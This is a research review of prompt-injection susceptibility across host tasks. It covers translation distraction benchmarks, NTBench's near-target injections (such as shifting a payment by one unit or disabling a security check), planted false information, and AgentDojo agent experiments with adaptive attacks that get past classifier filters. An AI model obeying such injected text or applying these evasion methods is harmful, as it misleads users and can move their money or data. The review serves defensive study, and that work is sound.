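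The texts also differed a little between tasks. Translation had the shortest texts on average for all five kinds, and style transfer had the longest for four of them. If longer texts are more distracting, the difference in length explains some of the gap between the two tasks.

The evidence for stories is much stronger. Hwang and colleagues read the failures and found that in most of them the model had tried to answer the question. They also compared the length of input and output, which requires no judge. The stories averaged 744 to 905 tokens, depending on the task, and none of the four tasks should shorten a text drastically, yet most outputs were under 200 tokens. An output that short shows that the model did not translate or proofread the story, though it does not prove that the model answered the question.

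Longer stories made the problem worse. Hwang and colleagues had two models translate stories of four different lengths:

| Average length in tokens | 362 | 743 | 1,087 | 3,007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

They suggest that a longer story makes the instruction at the start harder to follow because it puts more distance between that instruction and the question at the end. Length seemed to give protection in PIArena, but it probably would not here, because translation, like summarization, requires the model to process the whole document.

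A warning in the prompt helped only slightly. When Hwang and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to treat any question in the input as text and not to solve it, its average translation accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.62. The largest gain was for stories, from 0.00 to 0.13, but the same model scored 0.09 on translating stories in the main experiment, so the real gain there may be only a few points. Asking the model to reason step by step added about one point to the average, and putting the instruction after the text lowered accuracy for most kinds of text.

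Hwang and colleagues left summarization, which had looked like the riskiest task in several of the attack experiments, out of DIM-Bench because a summary can take many acceptable forms. One user might want a summary of a multiple-choice question to keep its options, while another might prefer a sentence on what the question is about, and a judge cannot tell which the user had in mind. They checked some summaries by hand and found that models sometimes solved the problem instead of summarizing it. Without summarization, DIM-Bench cannot show whether models are more or less easily distracted when summarizing than when translating.

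### Model size

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection*, tested whether larger models are better at distinguishing their task from the text they are given to work on. The models they tested are now obsolete. They took 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions in English, and prepared versions in German, French, Romanian and Russian. Models had to translate each question into or out of English. The question stood alone in the plain condition, while in the attack condition it followed an instruction to answer the question and not translate it.

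The usual measure of translation quality, BLEU, counts overlapping words and phrases between the output and a reference translation. It detects answers poorly because an answer often repeats much of the question. In one example, a good translation scored 23 and an answer scored 39. Sun and Miceli-Barone therefore counted how many outputs ended with a question mark.

Larger models generally did better on plain questions, but some model families got worse with size when the text also contained a hidden command. For example, when GPT-3 and InstructGPT translated such text into German and French, accuracy peaked at the second or third of four model sizes and then fell sharply.

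There were many exceptions:

- Two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were as large as the biggest InstructGPT model but reversed the decline.
- The base version of Llama 2 got worse with size when the prompt contained no example translation. A single example was enough to remove this trend.
- The chat version of Llama 2 first got worse with size and then better.
- T5 and FLAN-T5, the smallest families, showed no clear trend. A sudden drop in their German results came from blank outputs.

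Counting question marks also scored some failures as successes, because Llama 2 often just repeated the English question when it translated from English without an example. Sun and Miceli-Barone discounted those results and kept only the decline in translation into English. Larger models were therefore more easily distracted only in some model families and with some prompts.

They also found that models did worse when the question was in English, even with no attack. Average accuracy on plain questions was 90% to 93% for translation into English and 71% to 75% for translation out of it. Sun and Miceli-Barone suspect that a question is more distracting in the language the model knows best. The averages exaggerate the effect if they include T5 and FLAN-T5, which translated only out of English and had some very small versions. However, Sun and Miceli-Barone say the pattern held across model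 families.

The DIM-Bench results do not settle whether larger models are more accurate. Averaged over all 20 combinations, accuracy rose from 16% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 44% for the 70-billion-parameter version. But GPT-4o scored 47%, below the cheaper GPT-4o-mini at 56%, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 46%.

### Translation systems and chat models

A system trained only to translate should be less likely to answer a question instead of translating it. Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, could check this because the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ran their questions through every system in its general translation task. Nine were general chat models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B. The others were language models fine-tuned for translation, systems with other or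 undisclosed architectures, and four anonymous commercial services. The organizers gave the general chat models four example translations in each prompt.

The questions again came from TruthfulQA, and were tested in a plain condition and five attack conditions. The table covers the plain condition and the simplest attack, a sentence telling the system not to translate. "Question mark" is the share of outputs that end with a question mark. GPT-4o-mini classified each output as a translation, an answer or neither, and "translated" and "answered" are the shares in the first two categories.

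| Systems | Plain: question mark | Plain: translated | Plain: answered | Attack: question mark | Attack: translated | Attack: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat models | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Fine-tuned language models | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Other systems | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Commercial services | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.14 |

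Miceli-Barone and Sun also average several signs of a successful attack into one score. That score was about 0.27 even on plain questions, so it is not the share of attacks that succeeded.

The chat models were no more likely than the dedicated systems to answer plain questions. Even the 6% is probably mostly judging error. In English-to-German translation, the judge found answers in at most 0.2% of outputs from any of the six chat models with separate results. For Russian it found 2% to 5%, but the rate for the commercial services rose by about as much, and it seems unlikely that all these systems answered questions only when translating into Russian.

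This contrasts sharply with DIM-Bench, where GPT-4o correctly translated only 7 of 100 stories that ended with a question. The chat models at WMT were given four example translations, and each text was a single question with no passage to answer it from. Either difference could explain the gap. Hwang and colleagues did not try adding example translations, which would be an easy way to test the first explanation.

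Under the attack, the judge classified 46% of the chat models' outputs as answers, compared with 26% for the fine-tuned language models, 22% for the other systems and 14% for the commercial services. The true rate for the fine-tuned models was probably closer to that of the commercial services, since 95% of their outputs still ended with a question mark. The other systems' rate is less impressive than it looks, because they translated only 62% of the questions even without an attack.

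Individual chat models differed from one another far more than the groups did. In translation from English into Russian, the judge found answers in all of Claude 3's outputs, 87% of Llama 3 70B's and 11% of those from Aya 23, a multilingual model. Llama 3 70B's rate fell to 14% when the target language was German. Knowing that a system is a general chat model therefore doesn't help much in predicting how it will behave on a particular language pair.

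Two of the other attacks imitate a finished translation and then set a new task, and one of them also includes a sample question with its answer. Miceli-Barone and Sun attribute the high answer rates under these attacks to systems switching to answering, but some of the outputs counted as answers were clearly translations. When one commercial service translated the version with a sample answer into Russian, 99.8% of its outputs ended with a question mark, and they had a BLEU score of 83 against the reference translation. The judge classified 78% of those outputs as answers and none as translations, probably because a faithful translation of that text also contains a question and an answer.

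Commercial translation services may have since become more like chat models. Google moved Google Translate to its Gemini models in late 2025. Users could then get an answer instead of a translation by adding an English instruction below a foreign-language question, according to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*. Some commenters on the LessWrong post *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model* could not reproduce this.

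### Models from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of DIM-Bench on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest newer test is DistractionIF, from *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Each text contains three distractions. These are the kind of notes that get left in working documents, such as an editor's request to revise a paragraph or a remark about output format, rather than questions. The 13 tasks include translation, polishing, information extraction and conversion to a table. An output passes only if the model does the task, keeps to the required format and follows none of the distractions.

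Larger Qwen3 models did worse here. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, the pass rate fell from 66% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 38% for the 235-billion-parameter one. Su and colleagues think that small models treat the whole text as one block, while large ones read too much into it and try to separate the real content from directions for editing it. Turning reasoning on lowered the scores of the Qwen3 models with a conventional architecture, which have up to about 32 billion parameters. It raised the scores of the three that use a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network is active for each token. Su and colleagues also tested newer and stronger models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none was fully robust.

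The tiny model's pass rate of two thirds is surprising, because the test also requires it to do the task correctly. The standard for doing the task may have been low. Some of the distractions are also not really innocent, such as an order to ignore everything above and a false claim to the highest priority. Su and colleagues do not publish separate results for each host task, so DistractionIF cannot show whether translation is still safer than a change of style.

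Additional training partly fixed the problem. Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 generated examples, rewarding it for each of the five checks it passed. Its pass rate rose from 54% to 66% when the task and the text were in one message, and from 60% to 75.5% when the task was in the system prompt. Its scores on two general tests of instruction following rose by less than a point.

In at least one case, a small model from 2026 still answered a question it was supposed to translate. Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, built a test in which a higher-ranking message asks for a translation of a passage and a lower-ranking one asks for an answer to a question about it. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, describe an example from that test. Qwen3.5-9B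 was told to translate a French text into Korean, but the text contained a question about the Hershey–Chase experiment, and the model answered it in Korean. This single example doesn't show how often the failure occurs, and its text explicitly asked for an answer, which a DIM-Bench story does not.

### From innocent questions to attacks

A model that answers a question it should have translated has mistaken the text for an instruction, even though nobody was trying to confuse it. This is a bad sign for security, because an attacker can add pressure that ordinary text lacks. But a good score on innocent questions does not imply resistance to attacks. At WMT, the chat models and the commercial services were about equally reliable on plain questions, but adding one sentence produced a 32-point gap between their answer rates.

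A model's resistance to planted commands also doesn't show that it will translate or rewrite a question instead of answering it. Developers train models to resist planted commands, many of which show signs of an attack, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions or a request the user would never make. A model might learn to recognize those signs and still answer an innocent question, which has none of them. Developers may also train a model much harder against obeying attackers than against answering a question in a story, because the first error can send someone's files to a stranger, while the second spoils a translation.

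Even so, the two skills seem to overlap. Chen and colleagues trained models on 9,544 harmless exercises, each with one text-processing instruction in the system message and another in the user message. For example, the system message might ask the model to put the user's message inside tags, while the user's message asks it to swap the capitals. The correct output is the user's message inside tags, with its capitals unchanged. This resembles DIM-Bench's problem because the model has to process an instruction without following it.

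Chen and colleagues then measured *conflict resistance*, which is performance with a conflicting instruction present divided by performance without one. Averaged over ten test categories, it rose by 34 points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 19 points for Gemma4-12B-it. The tests included malicious instructions in the results of tool calls, which were very different from the exercises. The improvement suggests that resisting attacks is related to not acting on harmless instructions in a text. Chen and colleagues did not test attacks adapted to the trained models, so the improvement might not hold against such attacks.

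A model can also become too cautious about embedded instructions. In *IHEval*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to translate messages that contained an instruction to solve a maths problem. One error they recorded was a translation that left out the instruction.

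## Injected aims that resemble the right answer

Suppose someone asks a model to summarize a $500 invoice, and an attacker has added an instruction to advertise an unrelated product or to give the total as $50. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, call the advertisement an off-topic injection and the false total an on-topic one, because the false total changes the information the user wanted. These labels depend on the user's request as much as on the attacker's instruction. If the user had asked only for the supplier's name, the false total would be nearly as irrelevant as the advertisement.

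In the security-log experiment, labelling was riskier than summarizing under one type of injection and safer under another. Susceptibility may therefore depend on the combination of host task and injected task, which makes it harder to say whether some host tasks are riskier than others.

Injecting the same command under every host task does not keep the similarity between command and task constant, because a command about totals resembles summarizing an invoice much more than translating a poem. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports different success rates for different categories of agent task, but acknowledges that the differences partly reflect how closely each injected action resembled what the user wanted, which the experiment did not control.

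### Earlier evidence

In BIPIA, Yi and colleagues compared different kinds of injection on models that are now old. Injections they classed as relevant to the host task succeeded more often than irrelevant ones, especially on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Injections with a specific malicious aim, such as a scam, also succeeded more often than irrelevant ones. They suggest that the model's attention may favour text that bears on the task, and that the model may more readily accept an injection that does not conflict with the task.

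However, the test set used "relevant" in an unusual sense, for injections that told the model to write its answer backwards or in a cipher, an encoding, emoji or a rare language. Such an answer is useless to the reader but may be correct. The irrelevant injections asked for a different task, such as sentiment analysis. The result is therefore consistent with models accepting a command they can carry out alongside the user's, but it does not show whether they accept a command to give a wrong answer.

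Gong, Wang and Liu (2026), in *LocalAlign*, looked at wrong answers more directly. For 6,133 samples, they measured how far the attacker's desired response was from the correct one and how likely a model already trained against injections was to produce it. The correlation was −0.22, so closer responses were somewhat more likely, but distance accounted for only about 5% of the variation. Part of this correlation may be due to response length, because their measure of likelihood falls with every added token and so favours short responses, whether or not they are close to the correct one.

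### How NTBench builds its injections

The same team then built NTBench, a benchmark built around *near-target injection*, in which the injected text aims to keep most of a correct answer or action but make it wrong or harmful in one respect. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong and colleagues worry that a model might learn to reject anything that obviously abandons the user's task but still accept changes that look relevant to it. Such a model would refuse to replace a workshop announcement with a taunt, and would get a perfect score on a test that used only taunts, but it might move the workshop from 10 a.m. to 11 a.m.

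They define the idea as follows. Let *y*\* be a correct outcome, *d* a measure of how much two outcomes differ, and *D* the set of outcomes that are wrong or harmful for the task. The near targets at scale ε are

*T*(ε) = {*y* ∈ *D* : *d*(*y*, *y*\*) ≤ ε}.

A paraphrase of the correct answer does not count because it is not in *D*, although it is within ε. The taunt is in *D* but outside ε.

In practice nobody computes *d*. For a language task, a model first answers the user's request from the clean text, and this answer serves as *y*\*. For an agent, *y*\* is the next step in the benchmark's own solution. A second model then reads the request, the text and *y*\*, and writes pairs, each with a target and an instruction to produce it. On the *incorrect* track, this model is prompted for the smallest change that makes the outcome wrong in substance. On the *harmful* track, it is prompted for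 a change that would leave someone worse off if they acted on the result, for example by losing money or disclosing something private.

Some examples show how small the changes can be:

- **Question answering.** The user asks what the adrenal gland produces for the sympathetic nervous system, and the text names two hormones. The incorrect target names only one of them.
- **Summarization.** The user asks for the common symptoms of COVID-19. The incorrect target lists only the symptom of severe cases.
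- **Code completion.** The user wants the next line of a program. The incorrect target assigns a value to the wrong variable, and the harmful target turns off a security check by default.
- **Banking.** The user asks an agent to set up a recurring payment of 50. The incorrect target starts it a day late, and the harmful target raises it to 51.

For language tasks, a judge model discards incorrect targets that just give the right answer another way, and a similar judge checks that harmful targets are harmful. For agents, a simple rule discards any incorrect target that matches a later step of the correct solution. To check nearness, Gong and colleagues measured how much less likely each target was than the correct answer under a model. Depending on the group of tasks, the median gap was 53% to 74% smaller for incorrect near targets than for unrelated aims, and 45% to 61% smaller for harmful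 ones. They averaged over tokens this time, so the target's length should matter less.

Three experts also examined 600 of the remaining targets. By majority vote, they accepted 91.3% of the incorrect targets and 86.7% of the harmful ones for language tasks. For agents, they accepted 98.0% of the incorrect targets and 92.0% of the harmful ones.

### Results on seven models

The language part of NTBench uses 1,399 samples from ten of PIArena's datasets. The model receives the document as the result of a tool call, and a system message marks such data as untrusted. Gong and colleagues insert an instruction at a random position, with no added persuasion. On each track they try three instructions per sample and, for comparison, three of PIArena's original injections, such as advertisements and phishing links.

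The table shows the percentage of samples broken within three attempts.

| Model | Unrelated aim | Incorrect near target | Harmful near target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3 | 9.6 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4 | 19.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4 | 33.0 | 13.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9 | 35.7 | 12.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1 | 36.2 | 14.5 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2 | 36.7 | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5 | 51.3 | 32.8 |

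Six of the seven models look almost immune to injections with unrelated aims. Injections with incorrect near targets succeeded far more often against every one of them. The extra attempts don't explain the difference, because on each model a single attempt at an incorrect near target succeeded more often than three attempts at an unrelated aim. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rates were 15.9% and 0.4%.

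Meta-SecAlign-70B's developers trained it to prefer answers to the user's instruction over answers to an injected one. This seems to have worked on unrelated aims, but on incorrect near targets its rate rose from 3.2% to 36.7%, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Gong and colleagues point out that the models rank differently on the two tracks, since Gemini 3.7 Flash did best on incorrect targets and Claude Opus 5 did best on harmful ones. The evidence for Claude Opus 5's lead on harmful targets is weak, because 4.1% and 4.3% are indistinguishable with this many samples. But the gap between 9.6% and 19.2% on incorrect targets is much too large to be chance.

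### The same results by host task

With unrelated aims, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on at most 2% of the samples in any dataset, so its failure rate could hardly vary with the host task. With incorrect near targets, its failure rate ranged from 16.5% to 56.6%. The table gives the percentage of samples broken within three attempts for three models.

| Host task (dataset) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
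|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion (LCC) | 56.6 | 25.3 | 80.8 |
| Questions about research papers (Qasper) | 53.0 | 36.0 | 67.0 |
| Short summaries (Dolly) | 46.5 | 17.0 | 50.5 |
| Information extraction (Dolly) | 36.5 | 14.5 | 56.5 |
| Questions about a passage (Dolly) | 32.0 | 18.5 | 36.0 |
| Questions on retrieved passages (HotpotQA) | 27.0 | 25.0 | 44.0 |
| Questions on a long context (HotpotQA) | 23.0 | 17.0 | 45.0 |
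| Questions on retrieved passages (Natural Questions) | 21.0 | 15.0 | 35.0 |
| Summarizing several news articles (Multi-News) | 19.0 | 7.0 | 88.0 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD v2) | 16.5 | 22.0 | 36.0 |

Each dataset has roughly 100 or 200 samples, so most of these rates have a margin of error of 5 to 10 points. Neighbouring rows may well be in the wrong order, but the top and bottom of the GPT-5.6 Sol column are far apart.

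How the ten rank for safety depends on the model. Multi-News was the safest for Claude Opus 5 and nearly the safest for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the riskiest for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at 88.0%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was also unusually weak there against unrelated aims, which succeeded on 39% of its samples. A developer who judged news summaries safe from the Claude results would be wrong after switching to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

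Which task is more vulnerable also depends on what the attacker wants. On GPT-5.6 Sol, incorrect near targets had a success rate of 46.5% in short summaries and 27.0% in HotpotQA questions on retrieved passages. For harmful near targets the order reversed, with 7.5% for the summaries and 22.0% for the questions. The order also reversed on Gemini 3.7 Flash, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, though by less. On all seven models, changing the target from incorrect to harmful reduced success more in the summaries than in the questions. This is the clearest evidence in NTBench that risk depends on the combination of task and target, because the models, documents and number of attempts stayed the same.

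The reversal may occur because the harmful target for a factual question is often just another wrong answer. In the adrenal gland example, the harmful target is an answer to a paramedic that names the wrong hormone. In a summary, harmful and incorrect targets can differ more, so a model has more chance to detect that something is wrong.

The high rate for code completion may also be due to the task itself. A note in a program about what the next line should do is often meant for whoever writes that line, so a model completing code has good reason to follow it. The model also has to partly guess the correct next line, whereas in SQuAD the passage contains the right answer and the injected sentence contradicts it. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Qasper doesn't fit it neatly, since the model is also given the paper.

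None of these rates isolates the effect of the host task, because a model wrote new targets for every sample. Some tasks may have made it easier for that model to come up with a small, plausible error as the target.

### How much of the effect is nearness

The unrelated aims were further from the task than the near targets, and they also looked more like attacks. For example, a phishing link is more suspicious than a request to leave out one hormone. The harmful near targets help separate these two differences because they stay close to the task but ask for something damaging. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 13.9% of samples, compared with 0.4% for unrelated aims and 33.0% for incorrect targets, so closeness to the task and looking harmless both seem to matter for this model. Claude Opus 5 followed harmful near targets in 4.1% of samples and unrelated aims in 2.4%, but on five of the ten datasets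 its rate was lower for the harmful near targets. For this model, closeness seems to help the attacker mainly when the request also looks harmless.

The comparison may also slightly understate how well the unrelated aims work. Geng and colleagues matched each injection to its document, but Gong and colleagues drew theirs from the whole pool of 1,700, so many no longer seem to fit. In one of their examples, the text about the adrenal gland contains a phishing link apparently meant for a page about basketball. Injections that suited the document would probably have worked better.

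Some deviations could also occur by chance. An answer might omit one hormone without any attack, though it would almost never include a link to a phishing site. Gong and colleagues exclude deviations that appear in a clean run, but they do only one such run per sample. If each deviation had a 5% chance of appearing in any run, about 14% of samples would count as broken after three attempts even if the model ignored every command. Chance could explain all of GPT-5.6 Sol's 33.0% only if that figure were about 15%, which seems too high for a model run at temperature 0, where repeated runs give nearly the same output. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, 3% or 4% would be enough, so its 9.6% is weaker evidence that the model obeyed the commands. Replacing the command with a neutral sentence would be an easy way to measure how often the deviations occur by chance.

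Errors in the targets matter less for GPT-5.6 Sol. The experts rejected 8.7% of the incorrect language targets they examined. Even if every rejected target had succeeded, the model would have followed about 8% of the valid targets on a single attempt, compared with 0.1% for unrelated aims. The judge that scored the answers agreed with the experts in 91% to 93% of the 300 cases they checked, with little difference between the types of attack.

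The rates do not measure how often a real attacker would succeed, because the model that wrote the injections had the user's request and the correct answer. Someone who plants a sentence on a public web page usually has neither, though a supplier who sends an invoice can guess that somebody will ask for the total. Many near targets would also be worthless to an attacker. Starting a payment a day late, for example, doesn't put money in anyone's account. Gong and colleagues leave open whether an attacker with a fixed goal, such as a transfer to a particular account, would gain anything by making it look closer to the user's task.

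### Near targets for agents

NTBench repeats the comparison on two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, in which a model uses simulated tools for jobs such as banking or shopping. On AgentDojo, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 2.3% for unrelated aims to 32.4% for incorrect near targets, and Claude Opus 5's rose from 1.5% to 7.5%. On AgentDyn, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 2.1% to 32.0% and Claude Opus 5's from zero to 16.5%. Harmful near targets again succeeded less often than incorrect ones, with rates on AgentDojo of 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.8% for Claude Opus 5.

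These gaps are harder to interpret than those for language tasks because the tests of success differ. A near target that consists of a tool call succeeds as soon as the agent calls the right tool with the right key arguments. An unrelated aim succeeds only if the attack has its intended effect on the simulated environment, as measured by the benchmark's own check, and achieving that effect may take several steps. Gong and colleagues also tried each near target for agents on a separate model told to follow the injection, and discarded those the model could not carry out.

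The type of effect the attacker wants may matter as much as how close it is to the task. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web agents on 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 attempts at each. On every agent, injections meant only to change the answer succeeded more often than those meant to change something in the application. The rates were 81% and 29% for GPT-5.5, and 41% and 8% for Sonnet 5. A false total in a summary is close to the task and also changes only the answer, so part of the apparent effect of closeness in an agent could arise because the agent has no action to carry out.

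### False information with no command

An attack does not need to include a command. Without the words "Answer that", the injection "Answer that the adrenal gland produces only adrenaline" is a false statement, but a model that relies on the document may still give the same wrong answer. Geng and colleagues tested this case on Natural Questions, again with Qwen3-4B. They planted false information among the retrieved passages and counted how often the model gave the attacker's answer.

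The injected false information succeeded in 81% of cases. The strongest defence that still let the model answer was SecAlign++, which relies on the same kind of training as Meta-SecAlign. On the same dataset, it cut the success rate of plain commands from 49% to 5%, but it only lowered the rate for false information to 58%. Two defences that look for injected instructions, PromptArmor and PIGuard, made no difference. The detector DataSentinel lowered the rate to 44% by blocking the answer when it flagged the text. Another detector, Attention Tracker, lowered it to 1%, but the model could then answer no questions, even without an attack.

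The 81% may overstate how often the false information misled the model. The undefended model also gave the correct answer in 43% of cases, so at least 24% of its responses must have counted as both misled and correct. Some of those may have reported that the passages disagreed, which is arguably what a careful reader should do.

This failure is probably not disobedience. The user asked for an answer based on the retrieved passages, and the model gave one. The passages could mislead the model without giving it any instructions, which leaves the instruction hierarchy with nothing to enforce. The model's mistake was to treat an unreliable source as reliable. The SecAlign++ results support this view, since training that nearly eliminated obedience to plain commands left most of this problem in place. *Attacks by Content* (2025) treats such lies as a separate kind of attack and argues that teaching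 a model to recognize embedded instructions is not a sufficient defence against them. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reaches a similar view from attacks on real products. It argues that when an injection resembles social engineering, spotting it "becomes the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie".

The near targets in NTBench are harder to interpret. Each one is phrased as an instruction, and the original text that contradicts it is left in place. If a model names the volt as the unit of electric current because a document told it to, it has probably obeyed, since it must have seen the right unit many times in training. But a model that misreports a result from an obscure research paper may have taken the injected sentence for a correction. An experiment could separate obedience from belief by planting the same falsehood once as a command and once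 as a statement. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026) made a similar comparison for product recommendations. Planted claims shifted the model's choice more than planted commands did, though each condition had at most a dozen trials.

The task a model is given determines whether it can mistakenly believe what it reads. A translation system that accurately conveys a false statement has done its job, and so has a summarizer that reports what a document claims. A question-answering system that repeats the statement fails if the user wanted the truth, but not if the user asked what the document says.

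## Agents, and how much the user leaves to the text

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the user's request and issues a *tool call*, a structured command such as "read this file" or "pay 50 to this account". Software outside the model carries out the command and adds the result to the model's context. The model then chooses its next action based on everything it has read, and the loop repeats until the model gives a final answer.

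An embedded command has more chances to work on an agent than in a text task, because a command that fails to affect one action usually remains in the context for the next. It can also cause actions that a misled summarizer can't take, such as moving money. But the most important difference for comparing tasks is that the text may legitimately determine part of what the agent does, as with "Deal with this email". An agent paying a bill has to take the amount and the account number from the bill, and an agent working through a to-do list has to carry out the items on it.

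### AgentDojo

Several experiments below build on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. Its four *suites* are Workspace, Slack, Travel and Banking, each with its own tools and simulated data. Each suite contains user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, such as sending money to an attacker's account. Each suite also has places where an outsider could plausibly write text, such as a hotel review or the reference line of an incoming payment. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same suite, so the 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks in Banking give 144 cases.

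A program scores each run by fixed rules, mostly by checking what the agent changed in the simulated environment. For example, the attack succeeded if money reached the attacker's account, and the agent did the user's task if it paid the bill. Both can be true of the same run. Scoring this way avoids most of the trouble with judging summaries, but an agent that tries to obey the attacker and fails counts as secure.

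### Three levels of delegation

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, used this benchmark to ask whether attacks succeed more often when the user leaves more to the text. They left out Workspace because, in an early test, agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of its cases. They then sorted the 57 user tasks in the other three suites by hand into three levels of delegation:

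- *Fully specified*: the request gives the action and all its details, as when a user asks the agent to change an address and supplies the new one. A question whose answer the request itself determines also belongs here.
- *Parameter-open*: the request gives the action, but the agent must find some details in the text. An example is "Pay the bill in bill-december-2023.txt", where the file contains the amount and the payee.
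- *Action-open*: the request leaves the action itself to the text, as when a user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at some web address.

The first attack was AgentDojo's standard one, a fixed message written as if the user were asking the model to do something else first. With no defence, it succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of action-open cases, 63.9% of parameter-open cases and 43.3% of fully specified cases. For Gemini-2.5-Flash the rates were 83.3%, 54.6% and 36.2%. The newer GPT-5.4-mini was much more resistant, but its rates followed the same order, at 25.0%, 8.0% and 1.6%. Claude-Haiku-4.5 obeyed the attacker in only one of 389 cases, too few to show a pattern.

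These gaps are large, but Ma and colleagues did not assign the levels at random, and tasks at different levels also differ in other ways. The action-open group contains only four tasks (24 cases), three from Slack and one from Banking. Most of the fully specified cases come from Travel, and none come from Slack, which was the easiest suite to attack on both of the main models. Some of the apparent effect of delegation could therefore be due to the suite.

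The table uses the published figures for a rough check. It shows the measured success rates and, in brackets, the rates one would expect if every task had the average rate of its suite. It also includes results from AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, on which Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment.

| Model and benchmark | Action-open | Parameter-open | Fully specified |
|---|---|---|---|
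| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 88% (69%) | 64% (63%) | 43% (49%) |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, AgentDojo | 83% (63%) | 55% (53%) | 36% (43%) |
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | 74% (61%) | 58% (52%) | 24% (43%) |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, AgentDyn | 57% (59%) | 68% (54%) | 21% (44%) |

The mix of suites explains roughly two fifths of the gap between action-open and fully specified tasks, and probably less, because each suite's average already reflects its own mix of levels. On AgentDojo, most of the remaining gap comes from the high rate for action-open tasks, which is based on four requests. On AgentDyn, it comes mainly from the low rate for fully specified tasks, and Gemini-2.5-Flash was less vulnerable on action-open tasks than on parameter-open ones. The evidence that fully specified tasks are safer is therefore stronger than the evidence that action-open tasks are the most vulnerable.

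Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the labels are debatable. One of the four action-open tasks on AgentDojo is "Read the content on webpage www.informations.com", which names an action quite clearly.

Another problem is that 16 of the 17 fully specified tasks on AgentDojo only ask for information, such as last March's spending or the best-rated hotel in Paris, while almost all the parameter-open tasks ask the agent to change something. A hidden command to transfer money may stand out more when the agent has only been asked to recommend a hotel than when it is already making payments. On AgentDyn, however, 17 of the 18 fully specified tasks ask for a change, such as a new password or a refund, and the attack still succeeded in only 21% to 24% of cases. The difference between asking for information and asking for a change can't explain that result.

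### The exception in the daily-life suite

AgentDyn's daily-life suite, which covers jobs such as paying an electricity bill or reserving a table, does not fit the pattern. There, GPT-4o-mini with no defence obeyed the attacker in more than 66% of cases at every level. In the other two suites, GitHub and shopping, the rate never exceeded 25.4% for fully specified tasks under any attack or defence, but reached 77.8% for action-open tasks.

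Ma and colleagues found in the logs that agents in the daily-life suite made similar tool calls at every task level, and so met the injected text about equally often. They offer this as a hypothesis, and it seems plausible because one fully specified task in that suite, reserving a table at a given time, still requires the agent to visit a restaurant's website.

If the hypothesis is right, it also changes how to read the results from the other suites. An agent asked to change a password may have little reason to read a stranger's text, and an injection that the agent never reads can't succeed. Part of the safety of fully specified tasks may then come from agents reading fewer injections, rather than from greater resistance to the ones they read. Ma and colleagues don't report how often agents at each level read the injection, so we can't separate the two explanations. The distinction hardly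 matters to a user, because the agent is safer either way, but it matters for deciding whether the task changes how a model treats a command it has read.

A cleaner test would use the same job at all three levels. The user could ask the agent to pay 1,200 to a named account, to pay the rent according to the landlord's letter, or to deal with the landlord's letter. The agent would have to read the letter each time.

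### Adaptive attacks and defences

Ma and colleagues mainly wanted to test defences against an attacker who adapts. In their method, a language model writes an injection, receives a count of its successes, analyses the result, and writes a new version meant to work better. It does this six times for each attacker's goal. It does not see the defence or the agent's reasoning, and it has to write one text that works across many user requests. They required the final injection to be new, so it sometimes did worse than the standard message on undefended agents. Against GPT-4o-mini, for example, it succeeded 52.4% of the time overall, compared with 58.6% for the standard message.

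Against defences that filter text, adapting made a big difference. PIGuard is a classifier that scores each sentence of a tool result, and here the software deleted any sentence it flagged. It stopped the standard message every time. The adaptive attack got through to GPT-4o-mini at every level, and most often where the user had delegated most:

| Defence on GPT-4o-mini | Action-open | Parameter-open | Fully specified |
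|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 60.5% | 32.3% |
| PIGuard | 54.2% | 31.1% | 17.3% |
| ProtectAI (another classifier) | 45.8% | 18.5% | 3.9% |
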